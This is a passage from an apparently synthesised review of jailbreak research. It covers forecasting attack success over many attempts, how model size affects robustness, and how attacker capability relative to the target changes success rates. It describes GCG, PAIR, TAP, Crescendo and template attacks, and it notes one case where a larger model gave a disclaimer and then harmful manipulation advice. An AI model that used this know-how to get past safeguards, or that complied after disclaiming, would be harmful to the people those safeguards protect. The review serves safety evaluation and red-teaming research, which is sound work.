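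Five of the twelve combinations had a true ASR@1000 above 98%, which leaves little room for a forecast to be too low. On the other seven, SABER's average error was 2.3 points and the baseline's was 17.2, so the improvement does not depend on those five. The worst forecast was 82.5%, when the true value was 88.6%. Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous direction for a safety test.

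The formula also works in reverse, to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs for a chosen ASR:

N = n × [(1 − ASR@n) / (1 − chosen ASR)]^(1/α)

In the example above, reaching 95% would take about 7,700 attempts. This estimate is very sensitive to α. If α were 0.27 instead of 0.37, it would be about 39,000. Feng and colleagues report three tests of this calculation, each based on 200 attempts per request. The predictions were 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true figures were 484, 320 and 223. These are good results, but all the true figures were less than 2.5 times the 200 attempts already made.

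With a fixed number of attempts, a tester can often estimate α more precisely by spreading them over more requests. In simulations with 10,000 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about 10 attempts at each of 1,000 requests. Real benchmarks often have too few requests for this. When Feng and colleagues used only 40 of the 159 HarmBench requests, the average error rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

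### Why two attacks can change places

Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues compared random text variation with ADV-LLM, a model trained to write strings to add to the request. ADV-LLM had the higher ASR@1, but random variation had overtaken it by 15 attempts. The table shows the ASR implied by their fitted distributions, which explain the reversal.

| Attempts | ADV-LLM (α = 0.16, β = 0.44) | Random variation (α = 0.37, β = 2.14) |
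|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 15% |
| 15 | 52% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 90% |

ADV-LLM succeeds easily on some requests and almost never on many others, so extra attempts add little. Random variation has a lower average p, but fewer requests are nearly impossible for it to break. A higher α means the share of requests still unbroken shrinks faster as attempts increase. (The paper states this backwards in one passage, but its formulas are correct.) A red team that compared the two attacks on a single attempt would choose ADV-LLM, which is the weaker attack over many attempts.

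### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A deployed model also receives many different queries, many of them only once. Jones and colleagues therefore vary the query. For one kind of harmful output, they use a smaller test of m queries to predict how dangerous the worst of n different queries will be. This forecast depends on the queries with the highest p, unlike the forecasts described so far, which depend on the requests with the lowest.

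A query's elicitation probability is the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if every query has a low elicitation probability, the total risk can be high when there are many queries.

To forecast the worst query, let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. This is roughly the highest value to expect among n queries. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p to a score:

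ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and spreads out values that would otherwise crowd together near zero. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the highest value in a large sample tends towards one of three standard distributions under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to one of these, the Gumbel distribution. The share of queries with a score above ψ, written S(ψ), then falls exponentially when ψ is high, so its logarithm is a straight line:

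log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a below zero

By definition, a share 1/n of queries lies above the score that corresponds to Q(n). Call that score ψₙ. Then

−log n = aψₙ + b, so ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a

(The published version has log n − b in the last step, which doesn't follow from the line before.) Since −log p = e^(−ψ), converting back gives

−log Q(n) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

Because a is negative, the right-hand side shrinks as n grows. This power law has the same form as the one for ASR, but uses the number of different queries instead of the number of attempts.

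For example, suppose the top query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the top query in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The negative natural logarithm of the probability has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, the probability will be 0.2% for the top query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the top query in 100,000. A developer could therefore see no harmful responses in the test and still have reason to expect them after release.

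Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. A version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances or biological questions. For each query, the researchers calculated the probability that the target model would produce one particular harmful sentence. A developer can calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to words, without sampling any responses. The researchers fitted the line to the ten highest probabilities among 100 to 1,000 test queries, then forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

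The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The forecast's average error was about 0.7 orders of magnitude smaller with 1,000 test queries than with 100.

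The probability of one exact sentence also understates the danger, because a model can give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 responses per query and checked each for a key term. Their forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5, but went only up to 10,000 queries.

Red teams can also use the forecasts to choose an attacking model. Jones and colleagues tested whether a fixed budget would be better spent on many queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, while always choosing the option that won more often would have been right 54% of the time. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

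### When forecasts fail

All of these methods assume that future queries will resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the "deployment" queries from the same generated set, so only the number of queries changed. In real deployment, users find new uses for a model and new jailbreaks circulate. A developer can build a more realistic test from past traffic, but it won't include attacks that nobody has tried yet.

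An attacker who learns between attempts can raise p, which the forecast assumes is fixed. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude such attackers. Suppose p is 0.001 for one request, and after 100 attempts the attacker finds an approach that raises it to 0.01. Even a tester who knew the original p exactly would forecast a 63% chance of success within 1,000 attempts, when the true chance is over 99.9%. The same approach may also work on many other requests, which would make the forecasts for those requests too low as well.

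A forecast can also fail because it assumes the wrong distribution, which more data won't fix. Feng and colleagues found that a Beta distribution passed statistical checks in nine of their twelve combinations. Some of the others had too many requests with a p near 0 or 1. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem when they tried the method on their own attack.

The most demanding test so far is in *Escaping Alignment*, which extrapolates from 100 altered versions of each request to 10,000. On two small Qwen models, the Beta forecasts of the share of unbroken requests were off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9, while Biroli's own distribution was off by a factor of about 1.2. A plain power law did worse than the Beta under most ways of labelling the responses, and its worst forecast was off by a factor of about 20.

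This is compatible with SABER's small errors in percentage points. If 2% of requests are unbroken and the forecast is 4%, the predicted ASR is off by only two points, but the predicted number of unbroken requests is twice the true number. Biroli's method also used more responses than the attack it predicted. It took 300 responses to each of the 100 versions, or 30,000 per request, which is three times as many as the attack.

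The few requests still unbroken at the end of a test determine the rest of the curve. If attacks have succeeded on 75% of HarmBench's 159 requests, the forecast depends on the other 40. In the example above, the anchored formula predicts that 57% of them will be broken by 1,000 attempts. If all 40 are unbreakable, ASR stays at 75% and the forecast is 14 points too high. Feng and colleagues give a version of the formula with a fixed share of unbreakable requests, but a short test can't measure that share reliably. The judge's false alarms can also make unbreakable requests look broken.

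How far a forecast extrapolates also matters. Jones and colleagues think that reaching billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation than they tested. This seems too optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million, compared with a factor of 90 for going from 1,000 to 90,000. Kazdan and colleagues are more cautious, noting that leading developers need to predict several orders of magnitude further than their own data could check.

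None of these tests used a recent leading model. The newest target was GPT-4.1-mini, released in April 2025, and Feng and colleagues say that models such as GPT-5.2 were too expensive to include. The published results for Claude Opus 4.5 on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark allow a rough check. Extending a straight line through the attack success rates after one and ten attempts gives 68% after 100 attempts, and the measured rate was 63%.

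On the most resistant models, every attempt in a small test may fail. The best beta-binomial fit is then a p of zero for every request, and the forecast is 0% at any number of attempts. Suppose a test makes 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios and all 2,800 fail. Even if every scenario has the same p, this rules out only values above about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. At 0.1%, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts in each scenario would still succeed in nearly two-thirds of them. A developer can use elicitation probabilities to calculate the chance of a harmful sentence that has never appeared in a test, but outside testers often can't see the word probabilities they would need.

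## Whether larger models are harder to attack

In the 2022 Anthropic experiment, only the RLHF models became harder to attack as they got larger, and only by one of the two measures. Researchers have since compared many more sizes, and their results suggest that size alone does not reliably protect a model. Larger chat models with safety training often resist a given attack better than smaller ones from the same family, but some families show no trend or the opposite trend.

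### Testing size with classifiers

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, compared models over a 1,500-fold range of sizes. They mainly tested Pythia, a family of ten open models, in versions with 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers trained every size on the same 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so the models differ little except in size. The researchers also tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which had 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 performs much better than Pythia, but Alibaba has published less about how it trained the models.

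Most of the tests used classifiers instead of chatbots. Howe and colleagues replaced the part of each model that predicts the next word with one that chooses between two labels, then trained the result on 20,000 examples of a task. They used six tasks:

- deciding whether an email is spam
- deciding whether a film review is positive
- choosing the more helpful of two assistants' conversations
- choosing the more harmless of two assistants' conversations
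- checking whether two passwords match
- deciding which of two words is longer

An attack succeeded if it made the classifier mislabel an example it had previously labelled correctly. Measuring this needs no judge, so the results avoid the judging errors that distort other success rates. The measure also works for very small models, since even the smallest Pythia model labelled 98% of emails correctly before any attack.

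A seventh task used the chat versions of Qwen2.5, which have had safety training. Howe and colleagues sent them harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, and GPT-4o judged whether the models had answered.

All three attacks were automated and added a short string to the text. The first tried random strings until one worked or the budget ran out. The second, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), improved a string over many rounds, using the target model's gradients to find promising changes. The third, BEAST, built its string one token at a time and kept the best few candidates at each step.

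On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% against the largest. On word lengths, size made no difference. On spam, the model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than the one with 124 million. These figures are medians over at least three training runs, so one unlucky run can't explain the spam result. Larger Qwen2.5 classifiers were somewhat harder to attack on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam, and not clearly on helpfulness. BEAST and the random strings gave similarly mixed results.

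The trend was more consistent among the chat models, where each larger model was harder to attack. Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training, because in their other experiments larger models needed fewer examples to learn from adversarial training. The explanation is plausible, but the chat test also differed from the others in its task and its use of a judge.

If anything, the chat result understates the advantage of size, because Howe and colleagues measured attack success only on requests that the model had refused when asked plainly. The smallest chat model refused about 56% of the requests and the largest 98%. The smallest model's attack success rate therefore leaves out the roughly 44% of requests that needed no attack.

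### The cost of attacking a larger model

Howe and colleagues also measured how much computing the attacks used. On any one model, the odds of success rose smoothly with the computing spent, C, and they fitted the relation with a straight line:

log(ASR / (1 − ASR)) = a log C + b

A tenfold increase in the attacker's compute multiplies the odds of success by 10^a, so the attacker gains less from extra compute when a is lower. In most combinations of model family, task and attack, a was lower for larger models, but it was higher for BEAST attacks on the spam task.

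Larger models always took more total compute to attack, but this would be true even if size added no resistance, because each query to a larger model uses more compute. To remove this effect, Howe and colleagues divided the compute used in the attack by the compute used to train the target. For Pythia, both amounts grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so equal fractions mean equal numbers of attack rounds. Larger Pythia models did take more rounds to break. Qwen2.5 classifiers of different sizes took similar numbers of rounds, so the larger ones took more compute to attack mainly because each query used more.

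*Risk Under Pressure* makes a similar comparison for chat models. The researchers attacked three sizes of Qwen2.5 with 200 HarmBench requests, allowing up to ten steps per request, and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. They used GCG and two attacks that don't need access to the target's parameters. In one, PAIR, another model rewrites the prompt after each failure. The other inserts the request into a randomly chosen jailbreak template at each step. Llama 3.1 8B judged the responses.

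Their main measure is the average computation spent per request when half of the requests have succeeded. The table gives this measure in trillions of FLOP, followed by the success rate after ten steps.

| Attack | Cost of 50% success, 0.5B | 3B | 7B | ASR after ten steps, 0.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 99% | 81% | 73% |
| PAIR | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 99% | 97% | 97% |
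| Templates | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 99% | 98% | 94% |

From the smallest model to the largest, the compute required rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for templates. Much of the 20-fold rise comes from the larger model using more compute per query. Running text through a model takes roughly 2 × parameters × tokens FLOP. By the study's own figure, the 7B model has about 15 times as many parameters as the 0.5B model (their names imply 14), so processing the same text takes about 15 times as much compute.

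If GCG had needed the same number of steps against both models, its compute would therefore have risen by at most 15-fold. The exact figure is slightly lower because the judge uses the same compute whatever the size of the target. The actual increase was 20-fold, about 1.3 times as large, so the attacker needed at least a third more steps to succeed on half of the requests. The rest of the increase would have happened even if the larger model had been no more resistant.

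The template attack's 2.8-fold rise in compute is harder to break down, because the judge is bigger than any of the targets and the published totals don't show its share of each step's compute. Since 2.8 is far below 15, the rise doesn't by itself show that the attacker needed more attempts.

The success rate after ten steps is a better measure of resistance because it doesn't depend on the cost of a query. It fell from 99% to 73% for GCG, but only from 99% to 94% for templates. Results were nearly the same on JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests that partly overlaps with HarmBench. The cost rose 19.8-fold for GCG and 2.7-fold for templates.

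Attackers can choose whichever working method takes the least compute. Against the 7B model, templates reached 50% success with about 6% of the compute GCG needed, so making GCG need more compute does little to protect the model. Attackers who want to use GCG can also save compute by developing the strings on a small model and sending them to a larger one. In the same study, strings developed on Qwen2.5 0.5B succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests against Qwen3 8B, far below GCG's usual success rate, and further steps added little.

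### When small models are simply incapable

A small model may fail to give harmful help because it lacks the ability. If the judge counts only competent answers as successes, the model will look safe, and attack success will seem to rise with size even if larger models are no more likely to comply.

One solution is to count any clear attempt as a success. *HarmBench* (2024) uses this rule, so a malicious program counts even if its code wouldn't run. By this standard, it found no correlation between size and resistance within six model families, from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, under four attacks. The rule didn't apply to requests for copyrighted text, where a response counted only if it contained the actual text. Success on those requests rose in the largest models, and the paper suggests that the smaller ones couldn't reproduce the text.

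Counting attempts can create the opposite error, because a judge may mistake a confused reply for an attempt. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, measured how common such replies are by sending 400 harmful requests to each of twelve models, first plainly and then inside published jailbreak templates. Pal classed a reply as incoherent if it neither clearly refused nor clearly complied. The table gives the results for the two model families tested at several sizes.

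| Target | Success, plain request | Success, template | Incoherent replies to templates | Template success minus incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 31.1% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 12.3% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 1.4% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 24.7% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 17.4% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | 2.1% | 15.3% |

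Template attacks succeed far less often on larger models in both families. The last column is a deliberately harsh test that assumes the judge wrongly counted every incoherent reply as a success. Under that assumption, the difference between the 0.5B and 7B Qwen models almost disappears, but the drop from 7B to 72B remains. The advantage of a 7B model over a very small one may therefore be partly measurement error. The judge was also least reliable where success was highest. Its agreement with a human reviewer (kappa) was 0.71 on Qwen2.5 0.5B and 0.91 on the 72B model.

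Templates raised attack success by 59 percentage points on the smallest Qwen model and by only 11 on the largest, but much of this gap comes from differences in how often the models complied without templates. Templates multiplied the odds of success by 18 on the smallest Qwen model and by 8 on the largest, and the factor ranged from about 6 to 18 across all twelve models. It was slightly higher on average for small models, but that difference nearly vanished when Pal assumed that the judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies. Larger models seem to benefit mainly from complying less often without templates, and they may have no special protection against templates.

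Repeated attempts can also hide the effect of size. Pal tried one template per request and found a large difference between the 0.5B and 7B Qwen models. At Pal's success rates, if every request to a given model had the same chance of success, ten independent attempts would succeed on over 99% of requests for both models, and on 74% for the 72B model. This may be why *Risk Under Pressure* found so little difference between 0.5B and 7B after ten template attempts.

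Incapacity also limits the harm an attack could do. A 0.5B model that gives useless answers to 71% of requests may be less dangerous than a 72B model that gives expert answers to 13%. Pal and *Risk Under Pressure* both count every success equally, so a falling success rate in either study doesn't show that the danger has fallen.

### When ability helps the attacker

Some attacks only work if the target can understand a code, keep up a role or learn from examples. Larger models tend to be better at all three, which can make them easier to attack. Canale's review of the evidence on size, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), includes one attack where the effect is clear. When an attacker fills the prompt with examples of compliance, larger models need fewer examples before they copy the pattern.

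Greater ability may also explain why the larger models in Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, gave unsafe responses more often than the smaller ones. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), the share of unsafe responses was 6.2% for the 1B model, 8.6% for 4B, 15.6% for 12B and 14.5% for 27B. When the researchers read the responses, they found that the larger model often gave an ethical warning and then supplied the harmful content in full. Asked how to manipulate a colleague into taking the blame for an error, the 1B model refused, while the 27B model gave a strong disclaimer and then explained how to do it, with suggested wording.

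In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that attack success can also peak at a middle model size. They tailored the attack to each open model by optimising the numbers that represent the prompt inside it, then converting the result back into text. Success was highest at 14B in Qwen2.5, 9B in the newer Qwen3.5 and 12B in Gemma. They suggest that a model's capacity affects both how well it understands a complicated attack and how well it recognises malicious intent. Understanding the attack would make it more likely to succeed and recognising the intent would make it less likely, so success could peak where a model has gained more of the first ability than of the second. They didn't test this explanation, and they warn against treating the peaks as evidence of a particular capacity threshold.

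### When models in a family differ in more than size

Pal's Llama comparison mixes two generations, with small models from Llama 3.2 and a large one from Llama 3.1. Pal also ran the small models locally, with parameters compressed to 4 bits, but used commercial hosts for the 70B and 72B models. Sampling settings differed between models too. The large drop in attack success between 7B and 72B therefore coincides with a change in how Pal ran the models, and Pal acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of that change from the effect of model size.

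In another experiment in the same study, Pal sent template attacks to a hosted copy of Qwen2.5 7B from five cities to test whether a request's apparent location matters. Success ranged from 45% to 51%, close to the 51% for the local copy. This makes hosting alone an unlikely explanation for the fall to 13% at 72B, although the two experiments used different mixtures of requests, so the comparison isn't controlled.

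Pal offers two possible reasons why *HarmBench* found no effect of size. The first is that many of the models in the new study were smaller than any in the HarmBench comparison, but this can't explain the drop between 7B and 72B, because *HarmBench* covered almost all of that range. The second is that optimised attacks may behave differently from fixed templates. The results from Wu and colleagues fit this explanation, since their tailored attacks didn't weaken steadily with size. In *Risk Under Pressure*, however, the optimised attack GCG weakened much more than templates did. The type of attack clearly matters, but no simple rule about fixed and optimised attacks fits all of these results.

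Safety training is a better explanation for some of the disagreements. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports that GCG's success rose from 33% on a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters to 55% on one with 32 billion. The same attack was less successful on larger Qwen2.5 chat models. The researchers say that many of DeepSeek's open models had limited safety reinforcement, and they argue that safety measures have to grow with the model. Their argument is consistent with the mixed results for classifiers in Howe and colleagues, whose larger models had no safety training. However, the DeepSeek comparison didn't vary safety training while holding size fixed, so it can't establish the cause.

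Even within one recent model family, whether larger models are safer can depend on the test. *aiXamine* (2026) reports that safety generally improved with size in Gemma 3, Llama 3, and Qwen3 and 3.5, with little further gain beyond about 4 billion parameters. *SSP-Bench* found nearly the opposite for Gemma 3. Results are also mixed for models that process images. In *MME-Safety* (2026), harmful responses became less common with size in Qwen3-VL, though they changed little between 32 billion and 235 billion parameters. In the same paper, harmful responses from InternVL-2.5-MPO became more common and more severe at the largest size.

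The inconsistency may come partly from the small number of models in each comparison. Canale notes that most studies of size and safety cover two to five sizes from one family. With so few models, one with unusual training can create or reverse a trend. The results also provide little evidence about the leading commercial models, whose developers rarely publish model sizes.

Differences between families are often as large as the effect of size. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, had a template success rate of 25.4% in Pal's test, less than half the rate for Llama 3.2 3B. Mixtral 8x7B, with 47 billion parameters, had a rate of 41.0%. Mixtral uses only about 13 billion of those parameters to process each word, which may make it a smaller model for this purpose, but that is still more than three times as many as Phi-3.5-mini has. When Pal subtracted incoherent replies, Phi-3.5-mini's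 rate fell to 16.2%, about the same as that of Llama 3.1 70B, a model 18 times its size.

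## How the attacker's ability relative to the target's changes success

The comparisons of model size changed the target but kept the attacker the same. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, varied both. They tested 22 attacking models against 29 targets, in more than 600 pairs, and found that success rose with the attacker's capability and fell with the target's. They also forecast that human red teamers will become ineffective as models overtake them. Their curve fits most of the models reasonably well, but the forecast depends on the choice of scale, and their data don't show which scale is right.

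### More than 600 pairs of models

The attackers were open models from the Llama, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen families, with their refusals removed. The targets were the original versions of these models and several commercial ones, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The targets all received the same safety instructions so that they could be compared more fairly. Newer models have since replaced all the attackers and targets.

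The attackers worked on the first 50 requests in HarmBench, using up to four methods that imitate human red teamers. PAIR and a tree search called TAP revise prompts that fail. Crescendo builds up to the request over several turns, and PAP rewords the request persuasively without using earlier responses. Each method made 24 or 25 attempts per request, so the success rates are ASR@24 or ASR@25. For each pair of models, Panfilov and colleagues kept the best method's success rate.

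Capability here means a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of subjects from law to physics. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score, with a rank correlation above 0.84. The highest success rate any attacker achieved against a target fell slowly as the target's score approached 62%, the best attacker's score, and quickly above that.

The study's design probably exaggerates how much success rises with attacker ability. The weakest attackers did not run Crescendo, and only the strongest ran TAP against commercial targets, so more capable attackers could take their best result from more methods. The correlation was 0.67 with PAIR alone, on a smaller set of pairs, and 0.62 on ClearHarm, a second set of requests on which all the attackers had higher success rates. Both correlations support the trend but are weaker than the headline figure.

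### How the capability-gap curve works

Panfilov and colleagues first put benchmark scores and success rates on a logit scale, which is the logarithm of the odds:

logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x))

On the logit scale, a score of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6. This spreads out differences near 0% and 100% that look small in percentages. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite logit, so the researchers changed them to slightly above 0% or slightly below 100%.

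The capability gap is the difference between the two benchmark scores on this scale:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

A positive gap means that the attacker is more capable. For each target, the researchers then fitted a straight line through the results of all its attackers:

logit(ASR) = k × gap + b

Converting back to percentages turns the line into an S-shaped curve:

ASR = 1 / (1 + e^−(k × gap + b))

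The constant b sets the success rate when attacker and target are equally capable, and k sets how much that rate rises when the attacker is more capable.

For example, the target Llama 3.1 8B scores 41% on MMLU-Pro, and the attacker made from Qwen2.5 72B scores 62%. The logits of these scores are −0.36 and 0.49, a gap of 0.85. The fitted values for this target are k = 1.45 and b = −0.43, so the logit of ASR is about 1.45 × 0.85 − 0.43 = 0.8, which is an ASR of 69%. The table gives the success rates implied by the published fits for three attackers and three targets, with MMLU-Pro scores in brackets.

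| Attacker | Llama 3.1 8B (41%) | Qwen2.5 7B (45%) | Llama 2 7B (21%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B (19%) | 12% | 53% | 1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B (40%) | 38% | 91% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (62%) | 69% | 99% | 12% |

Better attackers succeed more often against every target, but success varies at least as much between targets as between attackers. Llama 2 7B is by far the least capable of these targets and by far the hardest to attack. Along with the two larger Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B, it was much more robust than its benchmark scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that this is because Llama 2 refuses too readily, sometimes even harmless requests, and Llama 3 8B had adversarial training. Later Llama models fit the general trend.

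Panfilov and colleagues use a target's capability as a stand-in for its safety training, because developers rarely publish how much safety training they do. This works as long as more capable models also tend to have better safety training. The curve therefore doesn't measure the effect of the target's capability alone. An earlier version of the paper, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, called the relation a law, but "trend" is the better word.

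The curve also fit poorly for four of the most capable targets: o3, o3-mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It explained only 29% to 47% of the variation in their ASR, compared with about 80% for several of the Qwen models. Every attacker was less capable than these four, so the data cover only the lower part of their curves. The researchers ran their own tests on the attackers, without step-by-step reasoning, but took the commercial models' scores from outside sources. If the models could reason in those outside tests, the true gaps were smaller than they appear. However, the line fitted to Qwen2.5 targets came close to the measured success rates on commercial reasoning models that were not used in the fit.

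### What makes a model a good attacker

MMLU-Pro scores in psychology, health, philosophy and similar subjects predicted attack success better than scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that good attackers rely on persuasion and psychological insight, and they recommend that developers test models for these abilities before release.

The correlations were high for every subject, since capable models do well at most things. With only 22 attackers, the differences between subjects are weak evidence that some are more relevant than others. The science scores may also have been less reliable. The attacking version of Qwen2.5 32B scored 49% in chemistry and the original scored 31%, but their psychology scores differed by only three points. Random error in a test weakens its correlations, so the science tests could have looked less relevant because they were noisier.

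Some of the advantage of capable attackers comes from formatting their output correctly. Panfilov and colleagues counted an attempt as a failure if the attacker could not write its prompt in the required format. *RedCodeAgent* (2025) tested a system for attacking coding agents with each of three models as the attacker. The success rate was 74% with GPT-4o, 72% with GPT-4o mini and 58% with Llama 3.3 70B. Over a third of Llama's tool calls failed because of formatting errors, which the other two models almost never made.

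Panfilov and colleagues found that ASR@25 hardly changed when they kept the attacker the same and replaced the judge, the model that scored its prompts during the attack. Better judges were better at picking out the single most promising prompt, but this made little difference over 25 attempts because the attacker wrote equally good prompts whichever judge it had.

Training a model specifically to attack can make it much better at attacking without much change in its general ability, so benchmarks of general ability would not show the improvement. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacking model, from GPT-5.5. They gave both models ten tasks in which the attacker had to make a coding agent leak data. The two made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks. In a smaller experiment, they trained an attacker and a target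 against each other and saved copies of both during training. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly every copy of the target. *SIRAJ* (2025) also found that extra rounds against GPT-5 helped a specially trained attacker more than they helped DeepSeek-R1 without such training.

Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, though they note that attackers trained against one target often did poorly against newer ones. GPT-Red found working attacks on every earlier GPT-5 model, which is evidence that training on many targets can largely overcome this problem.

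A weak attacker can also reuse prompts from a stronger one. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks, suggests that attacks carry over best when the model that wrote them is more capable or more safety-aware than the new target. Attacks also seem to carry over better when the original target was harder to break. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) replayed successful attacks from a public contest on other models. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on every other model, 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5. The skill of whoever enters a prompt may therefore be a poor guide to the strength of the attack.

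### Will human red teamers become ineffective?

To forecast the future of human red teaming, Panfilov and colleagues represented a person by an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%. They kept this score fixed, let the target's score rise towards 100%, and read the success rate off the median curve. The predicted success rate fell steadily as the target's score rose past the person's.

How soon this happens depends heavily on safety training. The table applies the curves for two of the earlier targets to the same hypothetical person.

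| Target's MMLU-Pro score | ASR with the curve for Llama 3.1 8B | ASR with the curve for Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 89.8% | 39% | 94% |
| 95% | 18% | 76% |
| 99% | 2% | 8% |

Even on the second curve, the person eventually fails almost every time. But most of the drop in success comes from the last four points on the benchmark, from 95% to 99%. On the logit scale, that step is as large as going from 40% to 78%. A few errors in the benchmark's answer key would make scores in this range nearly meaningless.

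The choice of scale for the capability gap is an even bigger problem. Panfilov and colleagues compared four ways of defining the gap. The logarithm of the ratio between the two scores fitted the data slightly better than the difference between their logits, explaining 62% of the variation in ASR instead of 60%. On the ratio scale, a person who scores 89.8% can never fall far behind, because a perfect model scores only 1.11 times as much. Two models that score 56% and 62% are just as far apart, and a gap that size would hardly lower the predicted success rate. The researchers chose logits because they expect logits to work better for scores near 100%, but they had few models in that range to test this. The data therefore fit the logit prediction, that people will almost always fail against future models, about as well as the ratio prediction, that little will change.

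Benchmark scores are also a poor measure of a human red teamer's ability. Hardly anyone could score 90% across law, chemistry and psychology, but people still jailbreak models that can. They can spend days on one target, share what they find and, as Panfilov and colleagues point out, apply a trick that worked on one request to all the others. The attacking models in their experiments started afresh on each request and stopped after about 25 attempts.

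The forecast assumes that developers will keep improving safety training as models become more capable. The experiment provides no evidence that capability alone would protect a very capable model released with little safety training.

### Why capability hardly predicted resistance in public contests

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks that people had written for a public contest. It found almost no relation, with capability accounting for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies (2025), a member of the Institute's staff, presented the same result in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. More capable models tended to resist slightly better, but Davies attributed the large improvements to companies' investment in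 safeguards.

In data from *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a model's capability was only loosely related to its robustness to attack. For example, o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed substantially in robustness. GPT-4.5 was much larger and more capable than GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to attack.

Dziemian and colleagues found a relation of nearly the same strength in their later contest, in which 464 people attacked 13 newer models. The correlation between GPQA score and attack success was −0.31 (R² of about 0.096). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but 8.5% of attacks succeeded against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, however, more capable models were consistently harder to attack. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.73 and 0.29, so the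 result doesn't rule out a fairly strong relation.

Several differences between the studies can account for the apparent conflict between these results and those of Panfilov and colleagues, who found that target scores explained 83% of the variation in the highest success rate.

The 83% excludes the four early Llama models, the clearest cases of safety training outweighing capability. The contests included models from many companies, regardless of their safety training. Panfilov and colleagues also tested a much wider range of targets, from a half-billion-parameter model to o3. The contests covered mostly leading models, and a narrow range of capability makes any correlation between capability and attack success look weaker.

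The attackers also differed. An S-shaped curve is nearly flat where the attacker is far ahead, so if skilled people are still well ahead of every target in attacking ability, the target's capability should make little difference. Panfilov and colleagues saw success fall steeply because many of their targets were more capable than any of their attackers.

The number of attempts also matters. The Institute used the average success rate of fixed attacks, while Panfilov and colleagues let their attackers adapt to the target and counted the best of about 25 attempts. When the contest's organisers replayed its attacks, most models failed in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts, which leaves little variation for capability to explain. The contests also mostly tested whether an agent would break its rules or obey instructions hidden in other material, and knowing more science may not help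 an agent avoid either.

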